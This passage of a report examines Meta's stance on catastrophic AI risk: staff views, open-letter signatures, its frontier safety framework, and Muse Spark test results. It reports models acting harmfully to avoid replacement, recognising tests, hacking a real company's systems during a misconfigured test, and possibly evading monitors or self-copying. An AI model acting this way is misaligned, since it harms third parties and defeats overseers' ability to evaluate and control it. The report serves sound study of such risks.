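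AI risk may have played an indirect part in LeCun's break with Meta. His calm about today's systems depends heavily on his prediction that language models will stall, which Zuckerberg rejected when he staked the company on them. Anyone who expects current research to produce superintelligence soon can no longer argue that the danger is remote because nobody knows how to build it. But Zuckerberg could reorganise his AI teams without changing his mind about the danger, and nothing in the memo of 30 June, as Goldman reports it, suggests that he had changed it. LeCun's departure therefore shows that Meta had rejected his view of the technology, but it is poor evidence that the company had also rejected his view of catastrophe.

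### AMI Labs

LeCun named his company Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, after the research programme he had tried to promote at Meta. The company builds on V-JEPA, a design he created at Meta that learns from video and spatial data. He is executive chairman and says he is "too disorganized" and too old to run the company from day to day. The chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, founded the French health technology company Nabla, which is to have first access to AMI's models.

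LeCun's new company was seeking €500 million at a valuation of about $3.5 billion before it launched, according to *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025). LeCun chose Paris for its headquarters. Meta planned to partner with the company but not invest in it, which again suggests that he and Meta parted over priorities. Companies don't usually partner with people whose work they think worthless or whose opinions they find intolerable. LeCun has also kept his chair at NYU, according to the biographical note in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

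It is too early to say whether LeCun or Zuckerberg made the better bet. In July 2026 Kantrowitz told Bosworth that Meta had the computing power and the researchers but still no leading model. Bosworth replied that Muse Spark, the new division's first model, did very well on some benchmarks, and acknowledged that Meta was renting models from some competitors. The reorganisation had made Meta more competitive than it was with Llama 4, but it still did not lead. Its failure to take the lead does not vindicate LeCun, because the models ahead of Meta's were also language models.

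### FAIR in late 2026

FAIR still exists. In June 2026 Meta hired the three founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that tests and protects AI agents, and placed them in the lab, according to an internal memo obtained by Axios and described in Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops For Fourth Session*. One of them is Dawn Song, a prominent computer security researcher at Berkeley.

It is less clear who leads the lab. Fergus took over in 2025. Song's title is vice president of AI research, and Chow (2026), in *Meta's new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*, calls her the company's research chief, but that does not necessarily mean she runs FAIR. She reports to Friedman, according to a Chinese report, Wallstreetcn's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*. If so, one of the most senior scientists in LeCun's old lab reports to the head of Meta's AI products.

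FAIR's size is also uncertain. The Financial Times put it at about 1,000 people in early 2025. The 600 job cuts in October did not all fall on FAIR, but even if they had, about 400 of those people would have remained. Its current size also depends on how many others have since left and how many Meta has hired.

Meta still shares research, and its AI website lists publications and links to code it has released. In July 2026, Meta's *Reimagining Independence* promoted the use of two of the company's open models, SAM and DINO, in robots that assist disabled people at the University of Pittsburgh. Both models analyse images and began at FAIR. The lab's openness has lasted longest in work like this, which is useful to outsiders and reveals little that Meta needs to compete with OpenAI or Google.

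## Do the people who now build AI at Meta see the risk differently?

Some of the most senior people building AI at Meta see the risk differently from LeCun. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), had written about AI catastrophe before he joined. Shengjia Zhao, the division's chief scientist, has publicly warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks" from systems he thinks are close. LeCun accepts neither the warning nor the forecast that such systems are close. But the best-known people at Meta who hold such views joined in 2025 or later, and several had already stated them elsewhere. There is very little evidence about what the rest of Meta's AI staff think.

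### Wang's record

Three months before Meta hired him, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. The three treated superintelligence as a matter of national security, much like nuclear weapons. They worried that terrorists could use AI to design a virus, that one state could use it to dominate the others, and that people could lose control of a system that was improving itself.

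Their main proposal is deterrence. If one country builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, that country will be able to dominate its rivals. If it loses control, they will suffer along with everyone else. Either way, they have a reason to sabotage the project early, by hacking it or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argued that it already described the position of the AI superpowers.

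Someone who shares LeCun's confidence that AI can be controlled could still accept the argument, because a rival's fear of being dominated is enough to motivate sabotage. Timing is a harder problem for the argument. An AI project can approach superintelligence gradually and partly in secret, which makes it harder to detect than a missile launch, so a rival might strike too late or much too early.

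Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had little faith in a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the same capabilities that are meant to trigger one. They wanted governments to keep advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists and hostile states. That is hard to reconcile with open release, the policy Meta was best known for when Wang joined. Two months before the paper, Wang had bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post to tell President Trump that America must win the AI war. He was therefore worried about both catastrophe and China, and worry about China is a reason to build AI quickly.

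In 2024 Wang's company, Scale AI, also worked with the Center for AI Safety to release the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. A model that answers them well probably has knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, and the researchers also offered a method for removing that knowledge. Their next large project, Humanity's Last Exam, measures what models can do with very hard academic questions and has little to do with safety. Scale sold data and testing, so this work also advertised its services, and Hendrycks advised the company. Still, people who thought AI might help cause a catastrophe put a good deal of effort into the work, and Wang put his name to both papers.

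Wang's later warning about "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" fits this record. Hardly anyone proposes to leave self-improvement fully unconstrained, so he can build systems that help with AI research and say they are constrained without contradicting the warning. Still, he accepts that machines could escape human control by improving themselves, a scenario LeCun dismisses. The head of Meta's AI work is therefore not a risk skeptic in LeCun's sense, though he runs a division whose purpose is to build superintelligence.

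### Zhao, Yue and three founders of Virtue AI

Zhao gave his warning in a comment on "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026 in which employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI research. He wrote that the leading developers have almost reached AI that outdoes "even the best people" by nearly every measure of intelligence. He does not mention extinction, and his only remedy is a vague call for development driven by "responsibility and thoughtfulness". But he disagrees with LeCun about how close today's labs are to such systems.

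Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk, signed the same letter. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Yue had led research on safety and evaluation for Wang at Scale AI and was one of the researchers behind the weapons test. Her arrival suggests that Wang brought part of Scale's safety effort with him, though it doesn't show how much influence she has over decisions to train or release a model.

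In June 2026 Meta hired three founders of the security start-up Virtue AI: Dawn Song, Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo. According to an internal memo described in Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, Song and Li were to report to Nat Friedman, who runs AI products, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, whom Axios calls the head of FAIR. Asianet Newsable's account of the memo had said that all three were joining FAIR, LeCun's old lab, but the reporting lines make this clear only for Koyejo.

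The memo gives a practical reason for the hiring. Meta was shipping AI products "to billions of people" and building more capable agents, so it needed to keep them safe and reliable. A company that dismissed the risk of extinction would have the same need, because agents that leak users' data or send their money to thieves are bad for business. LeCun blames the rogue agents of 2026 on poor cybersecurity, so he could approve of hiring security experts without changing his mind.

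Song goes further than the memo. In 2023, as a professor at Berkeley, she signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. In her comment on "Pacing the Frontier", she wrote that AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software, and that many researchers think recursive self-improvement is plausible within a few years. She is still cautious about slowing down, which she calls a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that may never be necessary and could do more harm than good if done badly. She wants governments to prepare the means now because nobody can invent them safely in the middle of a crisis. She also wants any slowdown to be international and based on measured risk, and her warning against arbitrary thresholds that would stifle innovation is close to Meta's lobbying position.

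### A warning from inside FAIR

In December 2025, the month LeCun left, two researchers at FAIR, his old lab at Meta, published a paper that he would have had trouble agreeing with. Weston and Foerster (2025) wrote in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that AI systems will eventually surpass people at every task by a large margin, and that giving AI the ability to improve itself without proper guidance is "fraught with danger for humankind". The dangers they meant range from misuse to misalignment.

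They proposed "co-improvement" instead. Developers would build AI that is good at doing research with people, much as they have already built AI that is good at writing code. They would first write tests of how well a model collaborates at each stage of research, from choosing a problem to analysing why an experiment failed, and then train models to do better on those tests. The people and the AI would then use what they had learned to improve the AI further, and would work together on its safety too. Weston and Foerster argue that this would be faster and safer than leaving the AI to work alone, since people and machines currently have different strengths and people could steer the research. An autonomous system might adopt a definition of success that leaves out human needs. Stuart Russell had made a similar point with his coffee robot example, which LeCun dismissed in 2019.

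The proposal depends on co-improvement being faster than letting AI do the research alone, and the paper contains no experiment that compares the two. If co-improvement is faster, companies will adopt it out of self-interest. But Weston and Foerster also expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, and a human partner will then slow the research down. A lab under competitive pressure would be tempted to let the AI continue alone, and the first lab to do so would gain the most. Weston and Foerster also expect a successful programme to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, so co-improvement changes how people reach that point but doesn't avoid it.

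They have kept more of LeCun's outlook than the word "danger" suggests. They regret that industrial labs are publishing less, and they quote with approval a warning that companies shouldn't use fears of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when their real motive is competition. They accept "managed openness" when needed to prevent harm. They also believe that more capable AI will often be safer. For example, they think jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training, work because models don't understand that someone is tricking them.

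Jakob Foerster had already signed the 2023 statement on extinction as an Oxford professor, but he had worked at FAIR before going to Oxford, so his signature does not show where his concern began. Jason Weston, who has been at FAIR since 2014, shows that someone can take misalignment seriously after more than a decade in LeCun's lab, although he may well have done so all along.

### Meta's names on two open letters

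The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, is a one-sentence call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio headed the list of signatories, which also included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun did not sign, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted. In October 2024, the list included at least two people from Meta: Felix Juefei Xu, a research scientist, and Angie French, a director of marketing science.

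"Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatures when it launched three years later. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list that day and counted 62 signatories from Meta. Zhao, whose employer is listed separately as "Meta AI", brings the total to 63, of whom 52 gave their names.

| Employer | 2023 statement (minimum) | 2026 letter, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | more than 80 | 191 |
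| OpenAI | about 30 | 330 |
| Anthropic | about 15 | 533 |
| Meta | 2 | 63 |

Meta's share of the signatures from these four companies rose from under 2% to almost 6%. The change is even clearer among Meta's senior AI scientists. None signed in 2023, but Fortune (2026) listed the company's chief scientist among the 2026 signatories, along with his counterpart at OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic. The letter kept gaining signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison reported a total of 1,324 within a few days.

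Sixty-three people are a small part of Meta's AI workforce. CNBC put MSL at just under 3,000 people after the job cuts of October 2025, so the signatories would be about 2% of the division. The true share is probably a little lower, because some of them, including a content producer and an engineer in Reality Labs, work elsewhere in the company.

Fourteen of the 43 named signatories who gave a job title have one that mentions safety, security, alignment or something similar, and many of them probably chose that work because they were already worried about AI. Only one named signatory, Ananya Kumar, lists his team as TBD, the lab that trains Meta's largest models, though others may work there without saying so. Two of the 11 recruits from rival labs in Zuckerberg's June 2025 memo, Zhao and former Anthropic employee Joel Pobar, are named signatories. Experience at a company more worried about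 AI evidently did not lead most of the 11 to sign, though some may have left Meta or signed anonymously.

Wang, Friedman and Fergus are not on the copied list either. Wang's absence is consistent with what he wrote in 2025, when he doubted that rival powers would hold back voluntarily. He may also have thought it unwise to sign a letter his employer had not endorsed.

Meta's signatories wrote a fifth of the public comments (14 of 70), though they were only about a twentieth of all signatories. Michael Tontchev, who leads the platform for Meta's safety tests, expects superhuman AI within three to ten years and compares fighting a rogue one to playing chess against it: "You will just lose." Jason Bohrer, a safety researcher, says the risk of losing control is real. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist, thinks good outcomes are the most likely but that the chance of a catastrophe is high enough to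 take seriously. One anonymous employee thinks people have exaggerated the hacking skills of the best models and worries mainly about attacks on poorly protected hospitals. Lauren Deason, who works on evaluations, wants much more clarity about what pacing the frontier would mean.

### What a signature shows

The difference between 2 names and 63 is partly due to how the letters collected signatures. In 2023 the organisers took signatures from academics and public figures and published only sufficiently prominent names, which they verified by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The 2026 letter was for employees of AI companies and accepted anonymous signatures. A worried data engineer at Meta would have been less likely to appear on the first list than on the second.

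Signing the two texts also meant agreeing to different things. Someone who signed in 2023 accepted that extinction is a risk worth serious effort but endorsed no particular policy. The signatories of the 2026 letter, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, see a real risk that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask for a slowdown now. The request itself does not mention extinction, so a person could sign because they feared cyberattacks or sudden unemployment. The Decoder notes that some people signed with strong reservations, including a Google researcher who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good.

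Employers affect who signs too. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, so their employees could sign without contradicting their employer. At Meta, Zuckerberg soon argued publicly for speed. A signature from Meta may therefore reflect stronger conviction than one from Anthropic, and Meta's total may understate how many people there agree. However, about 17% of Meta's signatories were anonymous, compared with 24% of the whole list, which doesn't suggest that they were especially afraid to be named. More fearful employees may not have signed at all.

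A rough calculation shows how little the total reveals. Suppose that a fraction *f* of 3,000 employees agree with the letter and that a fraction *s* of those who agree decide to sign it. Then

*f* × *s* × 3,000 = 63

If one in twenty of those who agree with the letter sign it, 42% of the staff agree with it, but if half of them sign, only about 4% do. We can't tell from the list which figure is closer, and the share of supporters who sign almost certainly differs between companies.

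Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* contrasts Song's signature with Zuckerberg's views and suggests that caution makes more sense to people the further they are from top executives. But Zhao also signed, and he is about as senior as a scientist at Meta can be. The clearer division is between Zuckerberg and several of the people he has hired to run the research.

It is hardest to tell whether anyone at Meta has changed their mind. Song and Foerster were already on record in 2023, when both held university posts, and Wang and Yue brought their concerns from Scale AI. Neither of the two Meta employees who signed in 2023 is among the named signatories of 2026. Tontchev, however, was already at Meta in 2023, when he helped write the paper on Llama Guard, a model that screens users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. His case suggests that some people at Meta may have been worried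 while LeCun was still its best-known voice on the subject, but he does not say in his comment when he came to his view. No Meta researcher is known to have dismissed existential risk under LeCun and then signed the letter under Wang.

A survey could give better evidence than either list, but nobody appears to have published one that breaks down beliefs about AI risk by company. Katja Grace and colleagues carried out the largest survey of AI researchers in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents. The median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad was about 5%, but they did not report separate results for Meta.

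## How have Meta's safety commitments on catastrophic risk changed?

Meta's written commitments cover more dangers than they did while LeCun was chief AI scientist, and the company now publishes far more of its test results. In April 2026 it added loss of control, which its first framework had left out, to the risks it tests for. But it dropped its rule that it must stop developing the most dangerous models, and now allows work to continue if the safeguards are good enough. New laws explain much of the change in reporting and governance, while the people Meta hired in 2025 probably had more influence on the tests themselves.

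### Pledges to governments

In July 2023 Meta and six other AI companies made voluntary pledges to the White House. They promised to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, protect the weights of unreleased models and report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. The tests were to cover biological, chemical and radiological dangers, hacking, and a model's ability to copy itself. Meta had therefore already agreed to look for one sign of loss of control, since a model that can copy itself is harder to shut down. But the pledges applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, so they did not cover Llama 2.

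That autumn, before the Bletchley Park summit, Meta (2023) told the British government that the launch of Llama 2 showed its "thoughtful and careful approach". The company also described its red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In June, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had asked the separate question of whether Meta had any policy on when a model is too capable to release.

In May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025, to publish a plan for staying below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that level. In his letter on open source two months after the Seoul summit, Zuckerberg did not yet set such a limit.

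### The first framework

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. On its news site, Meta (2025) presented it as following from its commitment in Seoul. At the time, LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist and Wang was still running Scale AI.

In the framework, Meta (2025) started with the catastrophes it wanted to prevent and described "threat scenarios", chains of events that could lead to each one. It then asked whether a model would make any of these scenarios possible. In one scenario, attackers use AI to break into a well-protected corporate network without human help. In another, a small group with little training makes a chemical or biological weapon. A human attacker is responsible in every case. Deception and automated AI research appear in the framework only as abilities that could distort a test or make a model stronger.

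Meta said it was concentrating on the most urgent outcomes rather than "theoretical risks" that its technology might never pose. LeCun would have agreed, but any company with a limited testing budget might have made the same choice.

A model reached the highest risk level, "critical", only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without it. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* welcomed the admission that some models might be too dangerous to release, but asked whether a model would still count as unique if someone else's model could do the same. If not, the rule would have constrained Meta least when its rivals' models were already dangerous. Meta was usually behind those rivals, so its models would seldom have been the only ones able to do serious harm. The Center, an advocacy group that wanted binding safety evaluations,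 also objected that the framework covered only misuse while companies were building AI agents.

### What counts as a risk in version 2

Version 2, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026. Meta still includes a risk only if it meets four criteria:

1. **Plausible.** Meta can trace a path to the catastrophe and simulate at least one scenario along it.
2. **Catastrophic.** The harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
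3. **Net new.** Nobody can currently cause the harm at that scale or cost with existing tools, leaving general-purpose AI aside.
4. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the effects at once, or would have no feasible way to repair them.

The third criterion's wording about general-purpose AI is new. In version 1, Meta compared a model with all existing tools. These could include AI models already on the market, so the baseline could rise with every release, as in Zuckerberg's comparison with search engines. The new wording mostly corrects this, but Meta still defines an "uplift study", an experiment on how much a model helps people, as a comparison with people who have existing AI models.

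The first and fourth criteria leave out some serious dangers. Max Tegmark's scenario of a gradual, competitive handover to AI has no single moment of disaster and would be hard to simulate. Meta acknowledges that harms of this kind can be serious and assigns them to other internal processes. That is reasonable for a document that sets out what engineers have to test before a launch. It also means a danger's absence from the framework is not evidence that Meta considers it unlikely.

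### The three thresholds

Meta first rates a model without its safeguards, to see how much harm it could do if they failed. The rating determines what has to happen next.

A model is "moderate or lower" if it has relevant abilities but could not contribute substantially to any threat scenario. Meta can deploy it without special safeguards against catastrophe. A "high" model could contribute substantially to one if deployed, so Meta may deploy it only after adding safeguards and confirming that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. A model is "critical" if continued development alone could contribute substantially to a threat scenario, or if deploying it would uniquely enable one and Meta could not remove that risk. Meta must then meet conditions to keep developing the model, as well as to deploy it.

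| | Version 1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | The same two, plus loss of control |
| Main standard | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | The model could "substantially contribute" to one |
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
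| Lowest level | Release | Deploy |
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models | Those likely to exceed Meta's earlier models in a risk domain, and any trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
| Who decides | An unnamed leadership team | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Published evidence | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each closed or open frontier release |

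Meta has therefore made it easier for a model to be rated dangerous but weakened its response to that rating. The response at the high level changed only slightly, because under version 1 Meta also planned to add safeguards until the risk was moderate. The change is more important at the critical level, where Meta had promised to pause development while it investigated and not to resume until it had found adequate safeguards. The table of thresholds in version 2 allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. A later passage is stricter and permits further development only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. If Meta follows that passage, work on a critical model would still have to pause.

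Another qualification remains from version 1. Meta promises to protect the weights of critical-risk models only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It sets no such condition for high-risk models, so the exception for cost applies only to the models that would be most dangerous if stolen.

The wider definition of a frontier model is a clear improvement. Under version 1, Meta could have argued that the framework did not apply to its models if it had fallen behind its competitors. Meta now has to assess a model that is more capable than its own previous ones in a risk domain, even if OpenAI or Anthropic has a better one.

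Under Version 2, Meta also considers how easily people can remove safeguards from open weights. It tests whether attackers can get round a closed model's safeguards through normal access, but for an open release it also has to consider people who retrain the model. A model rated "high" that is safe only because it refuses dangerous requests should therefore fail the test for open release.

### Loss of control

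Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer or stop an AI system that could significantly affect the world, and have no realistic way to regain that ability. It examines the controls that would have to fail first rather than trying to list the disasters that might follow, and has chosen two failures that it thinks it can measure.

The first is losing the ability to evaluate a system's safety before deployment. This could happen because AI research speeds up until new abilities appear faster than anyone can test them, or because a system behaves differently in tests than in use. The second is losing the ability to monitor a system in operation, either because it disables the monitors or because it learns to act in ways they do not detect.

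Meta treats loss of control as something to test for now, while LeCun considers such testing premature. In a footnote, Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually result if an AI system stopped performing as intended and people could not regain control, though it does not predict that this loss of control will happen.

The tests have two stages. In the first, Meta checks whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, selectively change its performance when prompted, and pursue a competing side task without doing much worse on its main task. A model that can do any of these goes on to harder tests, such as research work typical of a senior engineer improving AI at Meta. Two hours looks fairly low compared with METR's estimates of the task lengths leading models can handle, though METR requires success only half the time.

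Meta also gives a test for whether AI progress is accelerating dangerously. It would look for models that reach the top of new benchmarks within six months of the benchmarks' publication. This would have to happen in several fields, on at least two recent benchmarks in each, over 18 months. The test is more precise than most warnings about recursive self-improvement, but by the time the pattern was clear, the acceleration could have been under way for more than a year.

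Meta lists other forms of loss of control for further research, including people becoming too dependent on AI to oversee it, and a system copying its own weights or acquiring money and computing power as an "instrumental means" to its goals. Stuart Russell made the argument about instrumental goals to LeCun in 2019, using his example of a coffee robot, and Meta now treats such behavior as a possible route to catastrophe. Self-copying, which Meta pledged in 2023 to test for, is among the topics that still need better tests.

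### Two officers

Wang, the Chief AI Officer, oversees all evaluation and mitigation. Summer Yue, the Director of Alignment and Risk, carries out this work and reports to him. Together they rate each model before safeguards are added. Afterward, either of them can demand further tests or improvements, and Wang has to approve deployment. He must also give Yue enough staff, money and computing power for the work, and both of them confirm any change to the framework.

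Naming two people makes responsibility much clearer than version 1's "leadership team" did. But Wang also runs the division that builds the models and needs successful launches. Yue can recommend against a launch, but nothing in the framework lets her overrule him. Employees' confidential reports of violations ultimately go to Wang and Yue, as well as to Meta's internal governance staff. The board oversees compliance, but Zuckerberg controls enough votes to choose its members. Outside experts may advise or test but have no veto.

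### Muse Spark before and after safeguards

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs and the first to go through the new process. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the results on 8 April, one day after the date on the framework. Much of the testing must have happened before Meta published the standards, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta chose the numbers in them before it knew how the model would score.

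Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rates the model as high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. The testers could not rule out that it would materially help someone make a weapon, though they did not conclude that it definitely would. Muse Spark scored 88.4% on the biology questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Scale AI had helped create, and 87.3% on a test of laboratory protocols.

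Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect persistent misuse and monitor suspicious users over longer periods. With these safeguards, the deployed system refused 98.0% of requests on BioTIER, a test of dangerous biology questions, and 99.4% on a set about chemical agents. GPT-5.4 refused 75.4% and 88.4%, respectively. Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower and approved the release.

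Muse Spark did much better on BioTIER than the framework requires. Meta's example of an acceptable result is 80% refusals or safe answers in ordinary use and 40% against attacks designed to defeat the safeguards. The second number is low. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of failing, an attacker who tried three times would get through with a probability of

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

Real attempts are not independent, and Meta can ban an account that keeps trying. But a system that only just met the 40% standard would have to rely mostly on other defences such as bans.

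Muse Spark's rating for cybersecurity was moderate or lower even before safeguards. Under the framework, Meta begins with simple hacking exercises and moves on to realistic ones if a model solves at least 75% of any category within ten attempts. That is a sensitive alarm, because a model with a chance *p* of solving each exercise reaches 75% when

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.75

which gives a *p* of only about 13%. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the exercises in Cybench, a standard set, on its first attempt, compared with a reported 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. But it completed none of the ten longer attack scenarios in another test.

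### Muse Spark and loss of control

Meta also rated the risk of loss of control as moderate or lower, mostly because Muse Spark was not capable enough to cause it. Muse Spark scored 64.8 on AIRS-Bench, which measures AI research ability, while three rival models scored between 74 and 79. In SHADE-Arena, where a model must complete one task while secretly pursuing another, it succeeded 8.8% of the time. It scored 89.1% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, far above the 40% that Meta gives as an example of an acceptable score.

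The most worrying result came from Agentic Misalignment, a test that places a model in an invented workplace and measures how often it acts harmfully, for instance to avoid being replaced. Muse Spark acted harmfully in 47.7% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51.4%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Muse Spark's score was just under 50%, which Meta gave as an example of an acceptable ceiling in a standard it published a day before the release. Meta describes the figure as illustrative, and nothing shows that it set the ceiling to suit its own model. Still, a limit that allows harmful behaviour in half of all cases offers little reassurance when two rival models scored zero.

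Meta would reply that a model can have bad tendencies but lack the ability to do much harm. That is a fair reason to release a weak model, but it becomes a poor one as later models grow more capable, unless their tendencies also improve.

Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested at a higher rate than any model Apollo had previously observed. If a model behaves better because of this "evaluation awareness", the test no longer shows how it will behave in use. Meta followed up and found evidence of an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to release the model. Meta concluded that its ratings most likely reflected the model's real abilities, but acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make an entire set of evaluations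 look credible and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

An outside human red team also found a handful of ways around the safeguards, most of which Meta fixed before launch. Meta also used PropensityBench, which the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes as a joint project between the university's researchers and Scale AI. Meta ran that test itself, so it is less independent than Apollo's work.

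### Later Muse reports

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* is a shorter report on a version of Muse Spark, and covers a selection of the original tests chosen to suit that version's abilities and use. The next full assessment, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026), deals with a riskier product, because outside developers could now build their own agents on the model.

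| Measure | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | High | High |
| Cybersecurity risk before safeguards | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out |
| Loss-of-control risk | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Cybench, first attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Agentic Misalignment (lower is better) | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| MASK (higher is better) | 89.1% | 95.7% |
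| Situational awareness | 29.3% | 55.1% |

In about three months, Meta's model had become much better at hacking. Meta added safeguards against misuse and again rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower in every domain. Meta still rated Muse Spark 1.1 well below its rivals on the hardest cyber tests. It completed 0.5% of the long attack scenarios, compared with 26.0% for GPT-5.5.

Harmful behaviour on Agentic Misalignment fell enough to suggest that Meta worked on the problem after the first report. But the model's score for situational awareness, its understanding of its own circumstances, nearly doubled over the same period. The model may have done better because its tendencies improved or because it became better at recognising a well-known test. Its honesty score also rose, which favours the first explanation but does not prove it.

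### The model that entered another company's systems

On 5 August 2026, less than four weeks after the report on Muse Spark 1.1, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular, the firm running the test, had misconfigured it and left the model with internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in a real third-party service.

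Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites sources who said that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had changed the company's internal systems. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) notes that Meta had not publicly confirmed which model it was. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". Ticong (2026), in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, reports that Meta told the BBC it would publish more once it had established the facts.

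Irregular told Reuters that this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and that there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". OpenAI's agent had found its own way onto the internet through an unknown vulnerability, while Meta's model used internet access that people had left open. LeCun's diagnosis of badly designed sandboxes therefore fits the Meta incident better than the one at OpenAI.

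The incident is consistent with Meta's rating for loss of control, because people could still shut the model down, but it exposes a gap in the framework. To find out how dangerous a model could be, Meta typically tests it without safeguards and with tools that bring out its full abilities. The test itself is therefore dangerous if the model can reach real targets. In the framework, Meta promises realistic test environments and protection for the model's weights, but it sets no standard for isolating hacking tests from the internet. It lists loss of containment only as a subject for future work.

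In a letter of 7 August, Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026), a Democratic senator from Delaware, asked Zuckerberg which internal standards governed the isolation of such tests, whether anyone at Meta had watched this one in real time, and who could approve a model with reduced safeguards. She also asked when Meta detected the breach and when it told the affected company, and requested a reply by 7 September. She treats the model's behaviour as "emergent" and autonomous, which goes further than Irregular's account. A model told to hack something, and connected by mistake to real computers, may not have identified its target as real. The transcripts she requested would help show whether it did.

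In April, Meta committed to promptly updating a model's preparedness report if the model was involved in a major incident. A revised report on Muse Spark 1.1 that explained the breach would be a good sign that the company treats the framework as binding even when the results are embarrassing.

### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades the leading companies.

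| Edition | Meta's overall grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | F | C (Anthropic) |
| July 2025 | D | C+ (Anthropic) |
| December 2025 | D | C+ (Anthropic and OpenAI) |

Meta's grade rose after it published the first framework and before Wang's team had time to change much, then stayed the same through that team's first months. The Institute changed its criteria and the list of companies between editions, so a one-grade difference is only a rough measure of change. All three editions came out before version 2 and the Muse reports, so they are little help in judging the quality of Meta's recent work.

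The Institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, was not reassured by that work. After the August incident, he asked why Meta thought anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable" (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Better testing does not answer his question, because a test can show that a system is dangerous without showing how to make it safe.

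### New laws or new people?

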